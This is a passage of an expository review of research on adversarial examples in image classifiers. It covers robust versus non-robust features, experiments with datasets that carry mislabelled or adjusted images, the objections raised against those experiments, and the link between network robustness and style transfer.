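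To the attacker, 0.4 is a small change. It is much less than the ordinary variation in the first measurement, but it is four standard deviations of the second. Ilyas and colleagues analysed such problems and showed that vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one the data imply. In their analysis, adversarial training makes the classifier treat the measurements as noisier than they are, which greatly reduces the weight on the second. They call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people decide which changes count as small.

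### A dataset that gives ordinary training some robustness

If fragile features in the data make networks vulnerable, removing those features should make even an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to choose them:

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, record the activations in the network's last layer before the output. These are the features that the network uses to choose a label.
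3. Take another training image at random and adjust its pixels, over 1,000 steps, until it produces nearly the same activations.
4. Give the adjusted image the label of the image from step 2.
5. Train a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way.

In the new dataset, the robust network's features still match the labels. Any other features come mainly from the random starting images, so they should tell a network nothing about the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made a second dataset in the same way from an ordinarily trained network. They tested all the networks on the normal CIFAR-10 test images, with attacks limited in the l2 norm:

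| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The control shows that adjusting the pixels did not by itself make the new network more robust, so the robustness in the third row must come from the robust network's features. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps of PGD, lowered the accuracy by no more than two points. Networks of other designs gave similar results, so the images don't merely encode the first network's weights.

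The new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. At a budget of 0.25, its accuracy was 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on new images made by the same method, and about 48% on normal test images. The first drop reflects overfitting, and the second reflects the difference between adjusted and normal images. The experiment shows that the data affect robustness even when the training method stays the same, but not that the adjusted images contain only robust features.

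### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The other experiment tests whether fragile features are useful on their own. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong target class for every training image and used PGD, with an l2 budget of 0.5, to make an ordinarily trained network assign the image to that class. They then labelled each attacked image with its target class, so to a person, almost every image in the resulting dataset has the wrong label. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested the network on unaltered images with their true labels.

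They chose the targets at random for one dataset. For the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so cats were labeled "deer" and dogs were labeled "frog". Besides CIFAR-10, they used Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and fish.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
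| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is the lower of the two but the stronger evidence, because images that look like cats are all labeled "deer" in that dataset. A network that relied on the visible features would call new cats deer and get almost none of the test images right. The 43.7% must therefore come from the small changes that the attack made. The network gave the shifted label, such as "deer" for a cat, on only 16.2% of the test images.

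When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the fixed-target dataset, the result reversed. The new network gave the correct label on 5.8% of test images and the shifted label on 65.5%. A small perturbation can't easily change the features that a robust network uses, so the new network could learn little from the attacked images except to match their visible features with the wrong labels.

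Other groups have confirmed the basic result. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) reports above-chance accuracy on five sets of medical images.

### Leaking robust features

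*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured a weakness in the random-target dataset. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by only 0.1. Random labels have no correlation with this feature, but if the attack always moves it 0.1 towards the assigned label, it creates a correlation of 0.1. A network that learns this weak but consistent signal can tell real cats from real dogs, so its good performance on clean images would come from a robust feature after all.

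To test this, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, for which one can calculate the effect of the worst attack exactly. A linear model limited to these features and trained on the random-target dataset classified 23.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Robust features can therefore account for at least that much of the new network's accuracy, and perhaps more, since a deep network's robust features would probably carry more information. Goh gives the new network's total accuracy as 88%, but that matches the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The total on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger share than the 88% figure suggests.

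On the fixed-target dataset, the same test gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The robust features there point to the wrong labels, and a small attack can't outweigh them. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had built the dataset for this reason. Goh agreed that the results on this dataset were better supported and that non-robust features plausibly explain most of them.

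Another objection is that the new network may just be copying the old one. Wallace showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that networks can learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled images. For example, if a mediocre network labels every image with a green background a frog, a second network trained on those labels can learn that green suggests frogs, which is often true. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but don't regard it as an objection. The new network can have a different design, so it isn't copying weights. If it is copying features, those features must be useful, because otherwise it would do badly on clean images.

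*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) disputes the idea that people can't recognise these features. It reports that the perturbations contain patterns that people can identify and that match the new labels, which helps to explain why networks learn from images that seem mislabelled. Even if that is right, small changes are enough to add the patterns. The finding would weaken the claim that non-robust features are meaningless to humans more than the claim that they are useful and fragile.

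### Problems with the definition

The formal definition of a non-robust feature is broader than the idea behind it. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh studied features that are weighted sums of the inputs, with weights a. For these, robust usefulness has a simple form:

$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\, \frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The numerator measures how far an attacker can move the weighted sum per unit of budget, and the denominator measures how much the sum varies in the data. Feature B averages 100 inputs, so shifting each by 0.6 moves the average by 0.6. The average varies by about 0.316, including the difference between the classes. The penalty is therefore 0.6/0.316, or 1.90, and subtracting it from 0.95 gives the −0.95 in the table above.

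Goh applied the formula to CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs, using the main directions in which the images vary. The directions that capture fine detail were less useful and less robust than the others, and no single direction was clearly both useful and non-robust. But adding up many of the less useful, less robust directions gave a feature that was useful but not robust, much like B.

A second construction exposed the flaw by mixing a robust, useful feature with one that is useless and easy to change. The mixture still predicts the label because of its robust part, and an attacker can reverse it through its useless part. It therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition includes such mixtures, but pointed out that the fixed-target experiment excludes them. An attack on such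 a mixture would change only the useless part. A network trained on the attacked images would learn nothing from that part about clean images, and the robust part would be paired with the wrong label. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition can express.

### Adversarial examples that carry no features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples don't use the features of the target class at all. The method attacks one network, f, while keeping ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, from being fooled. For an image with true label y and target class t, it minimises

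$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class. The second keeps the other networks, which differ from f only in their random starting weights, on the correct one. If a change added real features of the target class, the other networks would probably respond to them as well. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10 with these images, using an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

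| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the attacked images: correct label on clean images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the attacked images: shifted label on clean images | 40.4% | 75.9% |

These "bugs" fool the attacked network almost every time but rarely fool other networks, and a network trained on them learns only to associate the visible features with the wrong labels. An adversarial example alone therefore does not show that the network relied on a fragile but useful feature.

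In the PGD column, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, whereas Ilyas and colleagues reported the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2%. With a large l2 budget, Nakkiran found that the network gave the correct label slightly more often, at 33.2% to 27.3%. Networks can clearly learn from the fragile features, but whether they prefer them to the visible ones depends on the attack and the set-up.

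Adversarial examples can also arise when the data contain no fragile features. Nakkiran made images that were entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), apart from slight noise in the pixels, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear rule can tell the two kinds apart even if every pixel changes by up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of them, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image.

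The cause is label noise. To fit a black image labelled "white" and surrounded by correctly labelled ones, the network has to change its output very steeply, as in Bubeck and Sellke's law. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) also identified label noise as one cause of vulnerability, but found that removing the wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

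Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing the bugs in a network would therefore not remove its vulnerability. They also saw the new results as support, since the examples that failed to fool other networks were also the ones from which networks learned nothing about clean images. The objections don't refute this narrower claim, but they do refute the slogan in the paper's title if it is read as a statement about all adversarial examples.

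### Telling bugs from features

How common each kind is remained unclear. Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to measure it. They attack one network and show both the original image and the attacked one to four others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. If p is the four networks' average prediction, the score for an attack is

$$\frac{\text{JS}\big(p(x),\, p(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\text{average JS between clean images of the two classes}}$$

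where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score near 1 means that the attack changed the image's features about as much as replacing the image with one from the other class would. A score near 0 means that the other networks hardly noticed, so the attack probably exploited a bug in one network.

A separate test suggests that the two kinds differ. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to attacked images. Images from ordinary PGD kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for images made by Nakkiran's method. For Nakkiran's images, the attacked network returned to the correct label in 85.7% of cases.

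The next table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1. One of the networks was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly.

| Training | Budget | Robust accuracy | Share of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
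| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| SAM | 1/255 | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| Ordinary, on a "robust" dataset | 3/255 | 42.2% | 40.3% |
| Ordinary, on a "robust" dataset | 8/255 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

With a tiny budget, most successful attacks on an ordinary network exploit bugs. At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly all of them change useful features instead. Bugs are still common at 8/255, since Nakkiran's method found one for almost every image, but PGD follows the steepest route to the wrong class and usually finds features first when the budget is large enough.

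The SAM network shows that a network can become more robust without its features becoming more robust. Its accuracy at 1/255 was 12.6 points higher than the ordinary network's, and a much smaller share of the successful attacks were bugs. Yet the average l-infinity change needed to alter its features was the same as for the ordinary network, 0.013 of the brightness range, or about 3/255. For the adversarially trained network it was 0.051, or about 13/255.

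Crawford and colleagues also used the score to explain why the "robust" dataset works only partly. At 8/255, a network trained on their version of the dataset kept 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network that supplied the features. Few of the successful attacks were bugs, so the new network must have learned non-robust features again. When they used this network to make another dataset by the same method, the images resembled those from an ordinary network. They conclude that robust features are partly made up of fragile ones, so a dataset can't force a network to use only the robust ones. This weakens the claim that the first experiment separated the two kinds of feature, but not its finding that changing the data can make ordinary training more robust.

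The score rests on the assumption that networks with different starting weights learn the same features, so a useful feature that only the attacked network had learned would count as a bug. The cut-off of 0.1 is also a matter of choice. Crawford and colleagues expect many adversarial examples to lie between the two kinds.

### What a larger network's extra accuracy may consist of

A larger network is usually more accurate, but accuracy on clean data shows only how useful its features are, not how robust they are. Suppose a small network uses only feature A from the example above and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. A larger network might instead rely on the average of the 100 noisy inputs, which would raise its accuracy to 99.9% on clean inputs but lower it to 0.1% under attack. Or it might find two more features like A, each right 95% of the time and independent of the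 others, and take a majority vote of the three. Its accuracy on clean inputs would then be almost as high, at 99.3%, and would stay the same under attack.

Extra capacity can also reduce robustness by improving a feature the smaller network already had. A network that averages only 25 of the noisy inputs is right 93.3% of the time without an attack and 6.7% of the time under attack. Averaging all 100 raises accuracy without an attack but lowers it under attack.

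Results from real networks are mixed. In Su and colleagues' comparison, NASNet was far more accurate than AlexNet but much easier to fool, as one would expect if its extra accuracy came from fragile features. In most of the families that Tang and colleagues trained, however, larger networks were more robust. Neither result identifies the features involved. The tests on ordinary networks also use very small budgets, at which bugs account for a large share of successful attacks, so a larger network might do better just by having fewer bugs, as the SAM network did.

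The definitions don't settle which features a larger network will learn. Engstrom and colleagues stress that a network won't necessarily learn a useful, non-robust feature just because it is in the data, and that some such features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence. It compares pairs of networks with the same design, one ordinary and one adversarially trained (l2 budget of 1), on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, without attacking the networks.

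| Design | Only the ordinary network is right | Only the adversarially trained network is right |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.34% | 4.90% |
| ResNet-50 | 10.00% | 4.28% |
| WRN-50-2 | 9.40% | 4.33% |

The last column shows that fragile features can also mislead a network on clean images. Zhang and colleagues took the images that only the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had classified correctly and filtered out their fine detail. The ordinary ResNet-50 then classified 31.8% of them correctly. A similar but stronger filter lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the images that only it had classified correctly.

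The difference between the two columns is the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. It falls from 7.4 points for ResNet-18 to 5.7 for ResNet-50 and 5.1 for WRN-50-2, so the larger networks lose less when training discourages non-robust features. This does not show that larger ordinary networks rely on such features less, because an ordinary network may be using them on any of the images that both versions classify correctly. For WRN-50-2, that is 69% of the images.

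## How far the usefulness of non-robust features extends

Ilyas and colleagues called a feature useful if it helps a classifier label unaltered images from the same dataset. They tested usefulness only in classifiers that learn from labelled images. Other researchers have since changed how the network learns, the task and the kind of image, and have often found non-robust features less useful than robust ones under these changes.

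### Four kinds of learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared ordinary supervised learning with three methods that need no labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture and different outputs for different pictures.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
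- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from a picture.

Following Ilyas and colleagues' procedure, they made one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They did the same for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They trained each kind of network on each version, fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's outputs using the new dataset's labels, and tested it on normal images. A feature's score is its worst result across the four methods T:

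$$\text{score} = \min_{T} \; \frac{\text{accuracy after training on the feature alone with } T}{\text{accuracy after training on the original images with } T}$$

The table gives the ratio for each method:

| Dataset | Features | Masked | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 |
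| Tiny-ImageNet | Robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 |

On CIFAR-10, robust features therefore score 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307. For comparison, Li and colleagues quote 0.854 and 0.823 from Ilyas and colleagues' supervised experiments, where the two kinds look almost equally useful. The 0.854 seems to be a plain accuracy rather than a ratio, but their own supervised ratios are also close, with non-robust features slightly ahead. On Tiny-ImageNet the lowest ratios are 0.691 and 0.074, although the paper gives the overall scores as 0.672 and 0.134, and the gap is large in both cases.

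A score of 0.307 is low but probably reflects some usefulness, because a network with 80% accuracy on the original images would score 0.125 by guessing among ten classes.

Li and colleagues defend the worst-case rule with an analogy to backdoors. If someone stamps a yellow square on every training picture of a dog, the square predicts "dog" perfectly, though it has nothing to do with dogs. They argue that helping a classifier is therefore too weak a test of usefulness, and that a truly useful feature should help every kind of learner.

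The analogy is limited because the square predicts nothing in unstamped pictures, while non-robust features do predict the labels of unaltered test pictures. Ilyas and colleagues' argument depends only on the latter fact. So, for explaining adversarial examples, the new rule redefines "useful" more than it corrects the earlier definition. The score also depends on which methods are listed, since adding a fifth could lower the score but never raise it.

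Some training methods may also do little to make a network learn faint patterns. The changes that carried the non-robust features were limited to an l2 norm of 0.5, which is about 0.009 of the brightness range per color value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. If a network is trained to fill in missing patches, its error barely increases when it ignores changes that small, however well they predict the label.

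This can't be the whole explanation, because the failure also occurs in the other direction. Li and colleagues took non-robust features from a contrastive network and trained new networks on them. A new contrastive network reached 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised one reached only 18.71%, even though it was trained with labels. With features from a diffusion model, another diffusion model reached 31.08% and the other kinds of network reached at most 18.07%. Features from a masked model led to low accuracy in every kind of network, and a contrastive network did about as well with them (21.65%) as another masked model did (22.19%). Non-robust features thus seem largely specific to the training method, which limits their usefulness.

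Attacks follow the same pattern. Adversarial examples made on one supervised network also fooled supervised networks of other designs, but they transferred poorly to networks trained in other ways, even those of the same design. The difference is one of degree, however. In one test, an attack based on the full contrastive loss lowered accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simpler version, which only pushed the network's output for the attacked picture away from its output for the original, lowered it to 33.20%, and an attack on the usual classification loss lowered it to 0.78%.

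The robust dataset also had limits. When Li and colleagues trained the three label-free kinds of network on it, none kept more than 3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about the same as after training on the original images. Supervised networks did better, but their accuracy depended on whether training included random flips and crops, which are routine. With an l2 budget of 0.5, accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.49% with them and 8.24% without.

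### Recognising drones

*Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept supervised learning but changed the task. A one-class classifier has to recognise one kind of object, in this case drones, and reject everything else, including kinds of object absent from its training data. The classifiers were trained on 328 pictures of drones and 328 of birds, bald eagles and airliners, and the tests added other objects, such as airships and jeeps. Each classifier had new final layers on top of a small, frozen network pretrained on ImageNet.

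As in the random-target experiment, Lau and colleagues gave every picture a random label, "drone" or "not drone", and attacked it until the classifier predicted that label. They trained new classifiers on these pictures and tested them on other pictures attacked in the same way. At an l-infinity budget of 0.25, average precision was 0.996 for MobileNetV3-small, 0.998 for ResNet-18 and 0.496 for EfficientNet-B0. Guessing gives 0.5 on this test. They conclude that EfficientNet-B0 had learned non-robust features that were useless for the task. Because EfficientNet-B0 is between the other two in size, they also conclude that size doesn't predict whether such features are useful.

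The comparison between the three networks is weak evidence for either conclusion. The attack budget of 0.25 is about 64/255, eight times the usual budget on CIFAR-10. Changes that large can alter what a person sees. Lau and colleagues chose this budget because attacks at 4/255 had only a mild effect, but EfficientNet-B0's features did score above chance at 4/255.

More importantly, a high score on attacked test pictures may only mean that the new classifier has learned to recognise traces of the attack. Ilyas and colleagues tested on unaltered pictures. On that test, the classifiers trained at a budget of 0.25 had an average precision between 0.039 and 0.046, where guessing gives 0.035, so the non-robust features were close to useless in all three networks. This result supports the paper's title better than the paper's own comparison does.

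### Medical images

Medical images gave a more favourable result. Mouton and colleagues used five datasets from the MedMNIST collection: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound, all reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. For each dataset, they repeated the random-target experiment with two small WideResNets (WRN-16-8). They used 100-step PGD at 4/255 to attack the training images that the first network had classified correctly, then trained the second network on the attacked images.

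The second network did well above chance on all five datasets. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each class, was 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Doubling the budget to 8/255 didn't change the overall result. But random labels let some robust information through, as Goh showed for CIFAR-10, so part of this accuracy may come from robust features.

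Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on visibly corrupted pictures, with noise, blur, altered contrast and compression. The next table compares ordinary training with TRADES on two of the datasets:

| Images | Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Under AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
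| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points on unaltered pictures and raised it by 8 to 33 points on corrupted ones, except on the chest X-rays, where it didn't help. The accuracy of the networks that had learned only from non-robust features fell to just above chance on corrupted pictures, except on the X-rays. So a pattern that is useful on new pictures from the same source can become nearly useless when the pictures are slightly blurred or noisy.

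It is less certain how much of the ordinary networks' drop in performance comes from non-robust features. Adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses, and Mouton and colleagues note that training ordinary networks on corrupted pictures might narrow the gap. They also used one small network design and artificial corruptions. Pictures from a different hospital or scanner would be a better test of whether a doctor should want these features in a diagnostic system.

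### Useful on average, misleading in particular cases

Even on the pictures where a feature is useful, it is useful only on average, and may point to the wrong label in, say, 5% of cases. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases in ImageNet's 50,000 unaltered validation images. For a pair of ResNet-50s, they found 2,140 images that the adversarially trained network classified correctly and the ordinary one got wrong. With 17 robust networks, each paired with an ordinary one of the same design, the number ranged from 1,569 to 2,639.

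They attribute these errors to fine detail that misleads the ordinary network. Filtering out the detail corrected 31.8% of the 2,140 errors, but that figure overstates the detail's effect. The images were selected from those the ordinary network got wrong, so any change to them could only raise its accuracy. Applying the same filter to images that both networks got wrong would show how much of the improvement to expect from this selection alone.

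Their causal test was to move the detail to another picture:

1. Split a misleading picture into coarse content and fine detail.
2. Do the same with a picture that both networks classify correctly.
3. Combine the fine detail of the first with the coarse content of the second.
4. Check whether the ordinary network now gives the first picture's wrong label.

It did so in only 0.17% of cases. When Zhang and colleagues recombined the two parts of a misleading picture, the wrong label returned 99.9% of the time, so the splitting did no harm. They conclude that the detail misleads only when it lines up with the shapes in its own picture.

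The result may have a simpler explanation, because both networks found the pictures that received the detail easy, and a cue that changes a close decision may not change a clear one. Moving the detail onto other difficult pictures would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the test rules out the idea that the detail signals a wrong label strongly enough to change the decision on every picture.

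The set of images that mislead a network also changes easily. When Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% from the edges of the images and resized them, 738 of the 2,140 misleading images left the set and 873 others joined it. For most pairs of architectures, less than 15% of the images in either set were in both. The errors therefore depend on the combination of network and image, and few images mislead every architecture.

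Some of the errors may have nothing to do with non-robust features. Two ordinary networks with different starting weights would also each get some images right that the other got wrong. Without a comparison of two such networks, 2,140 is an upper limit on the number of errors in this test caused by the ordinary network's non-robust features.

### Features that share a pattern

All these experiments treat robust and non-robust features as separate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested whether they are. A non-robust feature might respond to a chance pattern in the dataset that has nothing to do with the object. Or it might respond to a small part of something people do see, such as the texture of a dog's nose, while a robust feature responds to the whole dog.

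To find out, they trained networks on non-robust features alone and tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, this training should not have helped. With random labels, accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images was between 21% and 24%, compared with 10% for guessing, when the network used for rebuilding was trained at an l2 budget of 1/16 or more.

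Leaking robust features could explain that result, so they repeated the test with fixed targets, where relying on robust features should push accuracy below chance. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was still slightly above chance, at 11.0% to 14.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it was between 21.8% and 24.4%, about twice the 11.1% expected from guessing. The CIFAR-10 result alone would be weak evidence, but the ImageNet result is stronger.

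Springer and colleagues read this as proof that some fragile features respond to the same patterns as robust ones. Another possibility is that the rebuilt images still contained fragile patterns, which would help explain why Li and colleagues' networks gained so little robustness from training on such images. On either reading, robust and fragile features are hard to separate cleanly.

The overlap is a problem for methods that sort a network's units into robust and non-robust, though Springer and colleagues did not examine individual units. One such method, from *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck* (2022), estimates how much noise each unit in a middle layer can tolerate without changing the prediction. It labels the unit robust if that amount is above a threshold and non-robust if it is below.

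Such a scheme cannot properly classify a unit that mixes both kinds of signal. Take features A and B from the earlier example, whose average agreement with the label was 0.90 and 0.95 before the attack and 0.30 and −0.95 after it. A unit that computes 4A + B goes from 4.55 to 0.25 and counts as robust because the result is still positive. A unit that computes 3A + B goes from 3.65 to −0.05 and counts as non-robust. Yet the two units combine the same signals in nearly the same proportions, and an attacker can remove almost all the usefulness of either. Goh built a mixture by hand to show that the definition allows this. Trained networks may produce such mixtures routinely, particularly if a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

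## Does robustness reveal which features a network has learned?

Discussions of robust networks often run together three claims about their features:

- Adversarial training changes which features a network learns.
- A robust network has features that people can recognise.
- A network whose features make sense to people must be robust.

There is strong evidence that adversarial training changes a network's features. It is less clear whether robust networks have recognisable features. Style transfer, a technique from digital art, is a good counterexample to the idea that sensible features make a network robust.

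### Style transfer

Style transfer repaints one picture, such as a photograph, in the style of another, such as a painting. The usual method, by Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, uses an image classifier as a measuring instrument:

1. Pass the photograph through a trained classifier and record the activations in one layer.
2. Pass the painting through it and record, in several layers, which channels tend to be active in the same places.
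3. Adjust the photograph's pixels by gradient descent until its channels are active together as the painting's are, while its activations stay close to those from step 1.

The record in step 2 has a number for every pair of channels i and j,

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

where F_i(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. If one channel responds to blue and another to swirls, a painting full of blue swirls gives a large value for that pair.

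Neural style transfer works well with VGG networks and badly with ordinary ResNets, although ResNets are the more accurate classifiers. *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* (Nakano, 2019) proposed an explanation based on a result from Ilyas and colleagues, who trained several architectures on ResNet-50's non-robust features and found that VGG learned them much less well than the others. VGG may therefore rely less on patterns that people can't see. If so, gradient descent would have to make noticeable changes to match VGG's record of the painting, whereas with an ordinary ResNet it could change invisible patterns and leave the picture looking wrong.

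Nakano tested the idea by replacing the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50 with those of an adversarially trained one and changing nothing else in the program. The pictures improved drastically and looked about as good as VGG-19's, apart from some extra noise and artifacts. Nakano judged them by eye after a small search for the best settings for each network and picture, so the close comparison with VGG-19 is uncertain. The difference between the two ResNets, however, was large.

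The experiment is good evidence that adversarial training changes a network's features. It doesn't show that VGG works for the same reason, because VGG could have non-robust features that differ from ResNet-50's. VGG's answers are almost as easy to change as ResNet-50's. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attacked both networks using PGD with an l2 budget of 3. On ImageNet, VGG-16 kept 0.35% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 0.13%. On the nine-class Restricted ImageNet, VGG-16 kept 2.17% and ResNet-50 kept 4.74%. A network can therefore have features that work well for style transfer and still have almost no robust accuracy.

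### Robust layers in a fragile network

AlexNet seemed to be another problem for the robustness explanation, because it was the hardest to fool of the 18 networks that Su and colleagues tested but had a reputation for poor style transfer. Nakano concluded that adversarial training might only mask the real reason most networks fail at style transfer.

In a reply to Nakano, Ilyas and colleagues reported that AlexNet does work if the method uses its early layers, as it normally does with VGG. They also found that the choice of network for the content record in step 1 hardly matters. Even an ordinary ResNet-50 will do. The style record in step 2 is what counts, and it comes from early layers, so they measured the robustness of individual layers:

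$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'} \|f(x') - f(x_1)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\big[\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|_2\big]}$$

Here f(x) is a layer's output for the picture x, and x′ is any allowed alteration of x₁. The numerator is how far an attacker can move the output, and the denominator is how far apart the outputs for two random pictures usually are. A low R(f) means the layer is robust. If the outputs for two random pictures are usually 10 apart and an attacker can move the output by 2, R(f) is 0.2. If the attacker can move it by 8, R(f) is 0.8, and the attack changes the output nearly as much as swapping the picture would.

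The first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Ilyas and colleagues then computed the style record from one layer at a time. Every layer of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 worked to some extent. In VGG and AlexNet, the early, robust layers worked but the later, fragile ones did not.

Layer robustness thus predicts success better than the robustness of the network's final output. The two can differ because a change that barely affects the early layers can grow in the later ones. This is still a correlation across a few networks, with success again judged by eye. Early layers also respond mostly to colours, edges and small textures, which make up much of what people mean by style, so their robustness may not be the only reason they work.

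R(f) also doesn't explain why VGG's early layers are robust, since VGG was trained in the same ordinary way as the ResNet that fails. Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) offer a different explanation in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*. They found that skip connections give ResNets feature maps with low entropy, in which a few large values dominate. For example, four equal activations have an entropy of 2 bits, but if one has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. A simple transformation that evens out the activations greatly improved the stylized pictures, even when the network's weights were random.

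A network with random weights can succeed at style transfer without having learned any features, so success at style transfer isn't enough to show what a network has learned. Wang and colleagues' explanation also fits VGG and AlexNet, which have no skip connections. But Nakano's adversarially trained ResNet-50 worked for style transfer even though it had skip connections. Adversarial training may also even out a ResNet's activations, which would reconcile the two results.

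Higher entropy doesn't always bring a network's features closer to human perception. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) reports that removing the skip connections from ResNets raised the entropy of their features but didn't make the distances between those features a better match for people's judgements of which pictures look alike.

### Reconstructing pictures from features

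Engstrom and colleagues looked more directly at the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They adjusted a starting picture until its activations matched those of a target picture, as Ilyas and colleagues had done to build their "robust" dataset. The result looked like the target, whereas with an ordinary network it usually still looked like the starting picture, although its activations nearly matched the target's. The adversarially trained network gave the same result with different starting pictures, including random noise, and even with targets from classes outside the training data.

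The network was trained on changes of up to an l2 distance of 3, but its activations didn't come close to the target's until the picture had moved much further than that. Training on small changes had also affected how the network responded to large ones, so this result goes beyond the definition of robustness, which is only that small changes are harmless.

Engstrom and colleagues also started from noise or a random picture and altered it to increase a single activation as far as they could. People could rarely interpret the patterns this produced with an ordinary network, but those from the adversarially trained network were recognisable. For the latter, the test pictures that most strongly triggered the same activation had matching content. They labelled two randomly chosen activations "long fish" and "insect legs". They could also add stripes to a photograph of an animal by raising the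 corresponding activation and stopping early.

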